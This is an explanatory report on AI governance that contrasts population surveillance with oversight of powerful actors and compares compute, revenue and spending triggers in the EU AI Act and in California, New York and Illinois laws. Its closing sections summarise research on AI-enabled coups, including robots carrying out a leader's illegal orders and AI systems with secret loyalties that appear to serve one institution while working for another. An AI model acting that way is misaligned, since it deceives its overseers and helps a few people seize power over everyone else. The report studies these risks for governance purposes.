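# Monitoring powerful actors instead of whole populations: transparency and leverage limits in AI governance

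## Watching everyone or watching the few

Proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) differ on whom to oversee. Some call for monitoring the many people who might misuse a capable system. Others focus on powerful actors: the companies, state bodies and individuals whose control of AI capability, money or reach lets them affect very many people. The second approach relies on two tools. Transparency requirements make an actor disclose specified facts to the public, a regulator, an auditor or a rival. Leverage limits cap how much one actor can do or impose through AI without other people's cooperation. The approach has no single founder, and "leverage limit" is not yet a settled term.

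The disagreement over whom to monitor is older than today's AI systems and starts from a problem with technology in general. If an invention let a small group kill millions of people, punishing them afterward would be too late, so someone would have to notice the preparations. One answer is population surveillance, which means monitoring everyone to find the few who might do harm.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

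The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most detailed case for that answer in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade.

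The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
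- Human motives vary widely, and the variety includes an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Secrecy would have failed because other physicists would have rediscovered the method, and a ban on the materials would have failed because they are so common. Deterrence does not work on people who accept their own destruction. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is in that group, or more than 7,000 people in 2019. If each of them destroyed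 a city, civilisation would not survive.

That leaves preventive policing, by which Bostrom means monitoring citizens closely enough to stop anybody who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. In his extreme version, the "high-tech panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and audio to the cloud. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer looks at the feed and can speak to the wearer, send a drone or call the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and software and human overseers watch the officers. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP, and savings on ordinary crime might repay it. The $140 is a hypothetical figure,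 not an estimate of the cost when he wrote. For the 7.7 billion people then alive, it comes to about $1.1 trillion a year, which is under 1 per cent of world output at purchasing-power parity and slightly over 1 per cent at market exchange rates.

Bostrom endorses less than this picture suggests. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims that it supplies a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and stronger global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He declines to judge the overall balance, and he chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" on purpose. Critics have sometimes missed this. A commenter objected that *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, had presented the panopticon as a cure-all that Bostrom was promoting, and the essayist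 conceded some sloppy wording. Still, the paper is not neutral throughout. Bostrom argues that the warning before a catastrophe could be as short as hours or days, so a state might have to build the capacity in advance and hold it in reserve. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", admits the risk, and says that it might be worth accepting.

One reply is that few people want a catastrophe for its own sake, and those who do have mostly lacked the skill or the means, while groups that use terror for a political end may respond to bargaining. Bostrom answers part of this by pointing out that nobody knows, even to within several powers of ten, how many willing people it would take for a given technology to bring disaster. Suppose the true number is equally likely to lie anywhere on a logarithmic scale that spans three powers of ten. Halving the number of willing people is a shift of 0.3 of a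 power of ten, so it changes the outcome in only about a tenth of the possible cases. If the scale spans six powers of ten, it changes the outcome in about a twentieth. Bostrom's own figure is a reduction in risk of 5 or 10 per cent. However, the calculation assumes that the technology is easy enough that anyone willing to cause a disaster could do so. Scarcity of skill is a good reason to doubt that any particular invention is a black ball, but it would offer little protection once one had appeared.

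Defence can also improve. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis". He discusses proposals to favour protective technologies over dangerous ones, but cautions that markets currently undersupply collective safety.

In AI governance, the strongest objection to watching everyone is that the watcher becomes a danger. Bostrom himself warns that a despotic regime could use the system to protect itself from rebellion, an intolerant majority could use it to police every deviation, and a world government that fell to a pernicious ideology might never permit an alternative. He suggests a design in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official sees only what a decision requires. Nielsen is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National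 Security Agency (NSA) seem to have done with the information they hold. He proposes research on "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees for liberty. Both designs are still hopes, since Bostrom says that further study is needed on how likely his is to be achieved in practice, and Nielsen leaves constructing his to later work.

Population surveillance also does nothing about a danger Bostrom places alongside easy nukes, in which powerful actors have both the ability and an incentive to devastate civilisation, even if ordinary people have no destructive capability. His main example is a nuclear world in which whichever side strikes first escapes retaliation. His AI example, in a footnote, is a race to build machine superintelligence in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival who takes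 greater risks. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could as easily make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's capacity for taxation, conscription and propaganda. His remedy for powerful actors is global governance.

Bostrom also describes measures that stop short of watching everyone. A dangerous technique may at first need special equipment and training, so that only the staff of certain laboratories could use it for some years. Screening those people would gain time. A few closely monitored firms could sell DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anyone buy the machines. Bostrom treats such measures as partial and perhaps temporary, but they are the closest his paper comes to oversight of the few.

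### Scrutiny that rises with power

A different tradition starts from distrust of whoever controls the cameras. In *The Transparent Society*, the science-fiction writer and physicist David Brin (1998) argued for "reciprocal transparency". His opening chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two near-future cities with cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In one city, only the police see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can view any camera from a wristwatch, including the cameras inside police headquarters, and an officer arresting a teenage shoplifter is careful to respect the teenager's rights because strangers are watching. Brin thought the choice was over who gets to look, because the cameras were inevitable and privacy laws would be futile against them. He believed the rich, the police and a technical elite would always have the better equipment.

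*The Transparent Society: A radical transformation that we should probably undergo*, a later forum post, applies this idea to Bostrom's problem. If someone published a recipe for a species-ending virus, biotechnologists could watch one another and notice who kept a copy or went to the laboratory at three in the morning. Commenters were less hopeful. One expected the scheme to stop halfway, with ordinary people fully visible and those at the top exempt for reasons such as national security. Another asked how much it helps to see what the police are doing when the police still have all the guns. Even with full disclosure, people can know exactly what a powerful actor is about to do and be unable to prevent it, and leverage limits are meant to address that problem.

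In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, the security analyst Bruce Schneier (2008) disputed Brin's case for mutual disclosure. He argues that it fails when the two sides begin with unequal power, because the stronger side gets more use out of each new fact, and he likens existing power to an exponent that sets the value of further information. Forcing openness on government is therefore generally good because it narrows the gap between rulers and ruled, while forcing it on laypeople is generally bad because it widens that gap. Schneier concludes that cameras belong on police officers, in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, and wherever officials wield power, but that programmes that watch everyone without cause, such as the NSA's warrantless eavesdropping, foster control.

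The cypherpunks, a loose movement of programmers and activists, had reached a similar view through technology. They wanted citizens to have encryption strong enough to conceal their words, actions and identities from governments. A slogan associated with the movement is "privacy for the weak, transparency for the powerful."

Brin disagrees, although writers who want more scrutiny of elites can easily mistake him for an ally. His answer to Schneier, *In Defense of a Transparent Society* (2008), rejects one-way transparency. He asks who decides which people count as a dangerous elite, and argues that elites will control the definition and exploit every exception. He would rather set elites against one another, unions against management and regulators against moguls, and let citizens pool their influence in campaigning organisations. Schneier's principle seems the better guide where power is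 very unequal, but Brin's question is fair, and any law aimed at powerful actors has to answer it. In AI, the usual proposed criteria are things an outsider can count, such as a company's spending or its stock of chips. The reasons for using them depend on how developers build AI systems.

### Why frontier AI has few makers

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, developers run the model on enormous quantities of text, images or other data, measure how far its output falls from the target, adjust the weights slightly to reduce that gap, and repeat. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation.

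Researchers estimate, as a rule of thumb, that training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. A model with a trillion weights, trained on ten trillion tokens, would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inference takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, or 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token for this model. Training it once takes about as much compute as using it to process or write thirty trillion tokens.

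A developer has to pay for a large training run before the model earns anything, and has usually paid for many smaller experimental runs as well. The developer also needs tens of thousands of advanced chips in one place or closely linked, the electricity to run them, and engineers who know how to keep the run from failing. Few firms design or manufacture the best chips. For these reasons, only a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are frontier developers, meaning that they train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Many others train smaller or less capable models.

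Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without repeating the training, so a thief who copies the file gets the result of the whole investment. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download such an open-weight model. Others keep the weights and sell access over the internet. As in Bostrom's arrangement for DNA synthesis, the provider can then see requests and refuse them, but this also means that one company may be reading what millions of people type. A developer can also use a model inside its own organisation, before releasing it or without ever doing so. Outsiders find this internal deployment the hardest use to see.

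### The argument in five premises

Applied to AI, the case for overseeing the few instead of watching everyone depends on five claims, and one could be false even if the other four are true.

1. The gravest capabilities stay with a few actors long enough to matter. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first holders to many others, is slow enough for oversight of those holders to prevent serious harm or to give everyone else time to prepare.
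2. Outsiders can identify those actors and can effectively watch or limit them. The claim covers governments as well as companies, and internal deployment as well as products on sale.
3. Overseeing the few costs less liberty than watching everyone. The duties fall on organisations and on people with unusual power, and most private life stays unobserved.
4. The overseer does not become the dangerous concentration. A body with the authority to inspect and restrain the strongest actors in AI neither turns that authority to its own ends nor falls under the control of the actors it oversees.
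5. Concentrated power is grave enough to be the main target. What a powerful actor might do through AI, by design or under the pressure of a race, is serious enough to come ahead of misuse by scattered individuals when governments decide where to direct oversight.

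## How laws decide which actors to watch

Legislators answer Brin's question about who counts as a dangerous elite with a trigger, the condition that brings an actor, a model or a use under a statute. A good trigger picks out the actors that matter, lets a company work out in advance whether it must comply, and lets outsiders check. AI laws and proposals use four kinds:

- A model trigger is a property of the AI model, in practice usually the compute that went into training it.
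- A use trigger is a task that somebody gives to AI, such as sorting job applications, and it applies whoever built the model.
- An entity trigger is a feature of the organisation, such as its revenue or its yearly spending on AI. Entity-based regulation starts from a feature of this sort.
- A reach trigger is the number of people who use a service.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should rely mainly on entity triggers. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House science office after writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. Their claim concerns the novel risks of the most advanced systems, which in the United States come from perhaps five to ten firms, and they do not want to abolish other kinds of regulation.

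They object to use triggers because the duties fall on so many people. Their example is HB 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and many corporate users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI decision with a "material impact" on access to jobs, banking, insurance and similar services. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement. Users are also badly placed to notice faults that arise in training, such as a tendency to deceive. A use trigger still suits harms that depend on the setting, like biased lending, but it is a poor way to oversee a few powerful actors because it spreads the work over thousands of ordinary organisations.

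### Why training compute is a weakening proxy

One advantage of compute thresholds is that a developer should know before a training run ends whether it will exceed the threshold, because large runs take a lot of planning. The law firm Pinsent Masons takes this point from the recitals (explanatory notes) of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the Act's threshold is meant to capture models at least as capable as the most advanced so far.

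Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often use proxies, but they doubt training compute is a good one because capability now depends on much more than that. Their main example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released the first version of o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. Such models do better on many tasks when they work for longer, and other leading developers soon copied the method.

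An example shows why this matters for a threshold. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token, training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both the European and the American thresholds for the most advanced models. At two FLOP per weight per token, the trained model uses 10¹⁴ FLOP to write an answer of 500 tokens. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundred times as much, and may be far better, but the training total stays the same.

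The gains were most visible in small models. Alongside o1, OpenAI released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A few months later, its successor o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that either small model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. They also ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

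Total training compute is also getting harder to define. Developers used to spend roughly 99 per cent of it on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By the time of the paper, industry observers put later stages at 10 to 20 per cent and rising. It is unclear whether the total should include compute that another model used to write training data, compute spent on a run that failed and had to restart, or compute used by a model that goes on learning after release. It is also unclear whether a new model counts as covered if it is built to a more efficient design that a covered model discovered. Two states could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to arrange their accounts to stay just under the threshold.

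Legislators can settle some of this by defining what counts. A recital to the AI Act counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) towards the training compute total. California's current law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good outputs. These rules make the total less ambiguous, but they cannot make it a better guide to what a model can do.

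A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross it, and a regulator with few technical staff has to spread its attention over models that are no longer near the frontier. Raising the threshold regularly would help, but small models that reason well would still fall below it.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, agrees with Ball and Ramakrishnan about the proxy, but his argument also creates a problem for their approach. While developers made progress mainly by enlarging pretraining runs, regulators could track chips and electricity, roughly estimate the next model's capabilities, and concentrate on a few rich companies. Caputo was writing in early 2025, when the press was reporting disappointing results from the largest runs, though others disputed that interpretation at the time. He expects many more companies to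 produce frontier models if scale stops being the main source of progress. A spending threshold would then fail along with the compute threshold, because both depend on frontier AI being expensive.

A law could instead cover developers whose models have specified dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan give several reasons against this. Researchers disagree about how to measure such capabilities, and the capabilities are likely to appear in the middle of training, when they are hardest to assess. A developer that comes under the law only once it finds a dangerous capability also has a reason not to look for one. This last reason seems to me decisive against a trigger based on capability alone.

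The AI Act reduces this problem for the largest models by shifting the burden of proof to developers, who must show that a model above the threshold lacks the capabilities in question.

### Risks that come from the organisation

Even a perfect measure of a model's capability would miss some dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe three cases that a rule about how developers handle their models would not address. In the first, a developer guards a powerful algorithmic secret badly, and a foreign adversary steals it and builds its own strong models. In the second, a developer fails to vet its staff, and an insider sabotages its safety-critical systems. In the third, a developer quietly abolishes the internal body meant to prevent such failures.

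Internal deployment raises a similar difficulty. If a developer uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets, the risk depends on the model and also on the people, trading strategies and other software around it. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. One might be a highly capable autonomous agent that doesn't know how to make biological weapons, while the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. A regulator that examined each model separately could miss the danger.

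The paper compares two established kinds of regulation. American financial regulators apply different rules to institutions according to features such as their size, because financial products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators focus on individual drugs. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and once a drug has shipped, the manufacturer can rarely make it more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is much more like banking.

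That is right for a model that a company runs on its own servers, where it can change the safeguards any day. It is less convincing for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer's later conduct hardly affects the copies, and the model is more like a drug already on the shelves. Entity-based rules can govern how a developer decides to publish weights, but they have little effect on what happens afterwards.

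### A billion dollars a year

The paper's sample statute covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Only spending on general models counts, meaning models trained on extensive and diverse data and intended to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above a typical human level. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and legislators could change it, count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a model test.

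They expect such a trigger to need less revision than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. A high figure would also spare start-ups. The law would no longer have to define a "new model", which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine existing models. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new capability it has found, and report big decisions in between.

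A developer could try to escape monitoring by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. Banking regulators ask whether firms are under common control, labour law treats an integrated enterprise as one employer, and courts can look behind a company to its owners. With so few firms at the frontier, an attempt would also be easy to spot. This reply is persuasive for subsidiaries but applies less clearly to genuine partners, such as a cloud company that pays for a laboratory's computing in return for shares. Accountants could also argue over what counts as research. Both problems matter less if the leading firms spend many times the threshold.

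The second objection is that the trigger covers too few actors. Dangerous capabilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need rules of their own. They admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict controls on possessing or using strong models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between states, so Ball and Ramakrishnan put more weight on making critical infrastructure resilient. Entity-based regulation would therefore still be necessary in such a world but not sufficient, and this limit matters more the faster capabilities spread.

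### The thresholds in force

Among general-purpose models, the AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most heavily. It presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" needed for this category when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, an unofficial copy based on the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still gives that figure. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence of its model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

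The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if it has equivalent capability or impact, according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria, listed in an annex, include the number of users, which is how the Act takes reach into account. This flexibility answers part of the case against compute thresholds, provided the Commission knows which small models to examine. Caputo suspects that the fixed number will matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because an agency with limited staff can use it to decide where to start.

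California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, combines a model trigger with an entity trigger. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which has two tiers. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and has basic disclosure duties. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

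The lower tier of California's SB 53 is easy to overlook. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes the law as covering only models whose developers meet the revenue test, but that test limits only the heavier duties. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet would fall in the lower tier however powerful its model, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it in full. California's law does block the simplest way of splitting a company to stay below the revenue threshold, because its definition of an affiliate includes any person who directly or indirectly controls the developer or is under common control with it.

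New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes an amendment that replaced this test with California's revenue test. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

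Illinois followed with SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The engrossed bill, a pre-signature version that the Illinois General Assembly lists as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same two thresholds. The Daily Herald's report on the signed law also gives the $500 million figure. Under the engrossed bill, a state agency would publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so the public could see which ones had accepted that the law applied to them.

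The EU's Digital Services Act is the main example of a law that selects actors by reach. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, take on extra duties once the Commission designates them. User numbers measure influence over people more directly than compute does. However, the rule covers a chatbot with that many users only if all or part of it counts as an online platform or search engine. A user threshold also can't identify a model that its developer uses only in-house, because the model has no public users.

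The difference between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP is large in practice. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example, at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above Europe's threshold but below the American states' threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed about fifteen models between the two thresholds and only three above the higher one, which were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. CSIS infers that the state laws would cover only xAI and OpenAI. That inference is too strong, because Epoch's figures are outside estimates, leading developers seldom publish their training compute, and the legal test is the compute they actually used. California's legislature evidently saw this difficulty. According to AGORA's copy, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

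### Five actors under three triggers

Applying each trigger to the same actors shows most clearly how the triggers differ. The figures below are invented for illustration, and R&D means yearly spending on general AI models.

| Actor | EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | California SB 53 | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory: 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $20 billion revenue, $10 billion R&D | Covered | Covered, upper tier | Covered |
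| Start-up that distils a strong model: 10²⁴ FLOP, $20 million revenue, $15 million R&D | Missed, unless the Commission designates the model | Missed | Missed |
| Trading firm with an internal model: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $2 billion revenue, $400 million R&D | Probably missed | Covered, upper tier, if the model is general | Missed |
| Defence ministry: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no revenue, $3 billion R&D | Missed | Upper tier missed, lower tier doubtful | Depends on the word "entity" |
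| Foreign open-weight developer: 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $300 million revenue, $600 million R&D | Covered, if it places the model on the EU market | Missed | Missed |

All three triggers cover the laboratory, but the European and Californian duties mostly apply to its models above the threshold. A small reasoning model from the laboratory could therefore fall outside those duties. Under the entity trigger, the model's size would not matter.

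Which thresholds the start-up crosses depends on what counts as its training compute. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the stronger model has a trillion weights and writes a trillion tokens for this purpose, generating them takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting that compute brings the start-up's total to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still well below Europe's threshold of 10²⁵. The start-up would cross that threshold only if the law also counted the stronger model's original training, 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier example, and it would still be below California's. It would probably have the AI Act's basic duties, which CSIS says begin at 10²³ FLOP.

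New York tried to cover distilled models. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, the original Act counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. The start-up still would not have been a "large developer", because it had not spent $100 million on compute. The amendment dropped the distillation clause. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

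The EU AI Act might not cover the trading firm's model. The Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. A firm trading its own money would seem to qualify for this exemption, while one that manages clients' savings with the model might not. California's definition of a developer depends on training, so the firm is covered even if it never releases anything. But the model must have broad training data and a general design, so a system trained only on market prices would not count. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger misses the firm because the firm spends too little, even though one of their own examples of risk is a model making money on financial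 markets.

A defence ministry falls outside these laws mainly because of how they define their terms. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and the ministry is not selling its model anyway. New York's Act and the Illinois bill define a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental body, which excludes the ministry. SB 53 does not include "person" in its own list of definitions, but a ministry without revenue could not reach the upper tier, and a US state would have great difficulty enforcing such a law against the federal government or a foreign one. The sample trigger applies to an "individual or entity", which on a literal reading includes a ministry that spends $3 billion, although the paper is plainly about businesses. A contractor that trains the model for the ministry could still be covered by these laws in its own right.

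Under the AI Act, supply can be free of charge if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. The foreign developer could therefore be covered if it publishes weights for Europeans to download, even though it is based elsewhere. In California, the same developer is below the compute threshold. If it trained its next model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would enter the lower tier, and if a large e-commerce group owned it, the group's revenue would put it in the upper tier. New York's law may apply more broadly than its drafters intended, since someone unconnected to the developer who runs a downloaded copy in Manhattan is arguably "operating" the model in the state.

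Legislators could cover more of these actors by joining the tests with "or". A law that applied above 10²⁶ FLOP or above $1 billion a year would cover the laboratory, the trading firm and, if its definitions included public bodies, the ministry. It would still miss the start-up and the foreign developer. To cover the start-up through compute alone, legislators would have to lower the threshold to about 10²⁴ FLOP, which many ordinary developers can afford.

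## What leverage means and how AI increases it

This report's working definition of leverage is how much an actor can do or impose through AI without needing other people's cooperation. Laws count spending, revenue and training compute because these are rough signs of leverage, which is harder to measure.

Leverage differs from capability, which is what a system can do. A ministry might own the most capable model in the world and still have little leverage, because a court and a parliamentary committee must approve every use. An officer with a mediocre model that steers ten thousand armed drones on his orders alone would have far more. Leverage also differs from wealth. Billionaires can buy cooperation, but the lawyers and guards they hire can resign. A civil servant on an ordinary salary might have leverage as the only person with access to a powerful AI system.

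Market power is the ability to raise prices or shut out rivals. A company that sold 90% of the world's AI translation would have a lot of market power, but it could hardly force anyone to do anything beyond paying more for translation. Financial leverage is also different from the leverage discussed here. It means borrowing to invest more than one's own capital would allow, and a data-centre company that has borrowed heavily may need its lenders' permission for every large decision.

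The definition has two verbs, "do" and "impose", because political theorists distinguish power to do things from power over people. A chemist who uses an AI system to design a new catalyst in an afternoon, without a team, has gained the first kind. Power over people grows when an official uses an AI system to read everyone's messages and stop the pensions of those who complain. Leverage limits are mainly about power over people, but an ability can become a means of control when others lack it. For example, a company with an AI system that finds flaws in software can repair its own programs, but if nobody else has such a system, the company can also break into other people's programs.

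### Why seizing power takes so many people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study for the research organisation Forethought, examines how AI could help a small group, or even one person, take control of a state. Its starting point is that even dictators depend on soldiers to carry out orders, civil servants to run ministries, and a large workforce to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, but a leader who could replace them with AI would no longer need their cooperation.

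The AI that Davidson and colleagues have in mind was well beyond anything that existed when they wrote. It surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and it can control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. They estimate how large an AI workforce one company might have by 2030:

- The largest AI company could have about 10²³ FLOP per second of compute.
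- Estimates of the computation in a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
- If AI matched people for the same amount of computation, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies.
- Each copy could work nearly five times as many hours a year as an employee, so the copies would equal 5 million to 50 billion workers.

About 20 million people worldwide work in research and development, counted as full-time jobs. The estimate ranges from a quarter of that number to 2,500 times that number, and Davidson and colleagues think the high end is more plausible. This range is too wide to show how far ahead such a company would be, but even 5 million researchers under one management would be unprecedented.

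In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, host Daniel Filan asked whether arms manufacturers had ever used their own fighter planes to stage a coup. Davidson knew of no case. He said the manufacturers would need soldiers to use the weapons, and soldiers are committed to the rule of law. Several competing suppliers would also have to collude. AI could remove both obstacles, because autonomous weapons can operate without soldiers, and one to three companies might end up with all the most powerful AI.

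### What a refusal is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how many helpers a plot needs. Suppose that an unlawful order fails if anyone refuses it, and that each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing. If the order needs 1,000 people, the probability that they all comply is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If it needs ten, the probability is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. A leader who replaced the other 990 people with obedient machines would therefore make an order that was almost certain to fail likely to succeed, even though each of the remaining ten was as likely to refuse as before.

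Real refusals are not independent. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which describes a military coup as a coordination problem. Soldiers dread a bloodbath and want to be on the winning side, so the plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. They may capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or gather the senior officers, tell them that everyone present has agreed, and count on nobody objecting. If such a bluff has a 1 per cent chance of convincing all 1,000 people, the probability that all of them comply is at least 0.01, more than 200 times the figure for independent refusals. Large numbers of people are therefore a weaker protection than the simple calculation suggests.

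The calculation also assumes that a single refusal is enough to stop a plot. Among 1,000 soldiers, a 1 per cent rate would produce about ten refusals on average, and most commanders could manage without ten soldiers. Davidson and colleagues cite coups that needed very few people. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In such cases the rest of the army only has to stand aside. Some refusals also matter much more than others. The commander of the troops around the capital can stop a plot that a hundred privates could not, so automating a few key posts might matter more than automating a thousand clerical ones.

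The example fits secret plots better, because one person who talks can ruin them. Anyone who tried to build a private army today would need many workers for a long time, and somebody would notice. Davidson and colleagues fear that AI and robots could design and manufacture the weapons without workers who might raise the alarm.

Copies of one AI model do not refuse orders independently either, so if 990 of them receive the same order, they will probably all obey or all refuse. They could be a stronger check than 990 soldiers if the model reliably refused unlawful orders, but they would be no check at all if it reliably obeyed them. The strength of this check therefore depends heavily on who decides which orders the model will obey.

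### AI that obeys one leader

Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors. The one closest to existing institutions is singular loyalty, their term for AI that puts the wishes of one person or a small group first. They do not expect this by default, because officials, journalists and courts would press for AI in the army and the government to follow the law. But leaders have legitimate authority and an interest in obedient systems, even if they aren't considering a coup, and they may get their way in a crisis.

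In one scenario, tension rises between two powers. The armed forces hurry to buy robots that replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first when they conflict. The robots then carry out some of his illegal orders.

Such a mistake is easy to make because the correct behaviour is hard to specify. A robot that obeys only lawful orders needs a way to tell which orders are lawful, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about that. Armies may also be reluctant to let a machine overrule an officer. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control over the military, but he is not confident that its text would forbid a robot army loyal to the president.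 He adds that a president who tried this would not need a brilliant AI strategist, because the plan is obvious.

### Loyalties that nobody else can see

An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely beneficiary, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also try to create such a loyalty.

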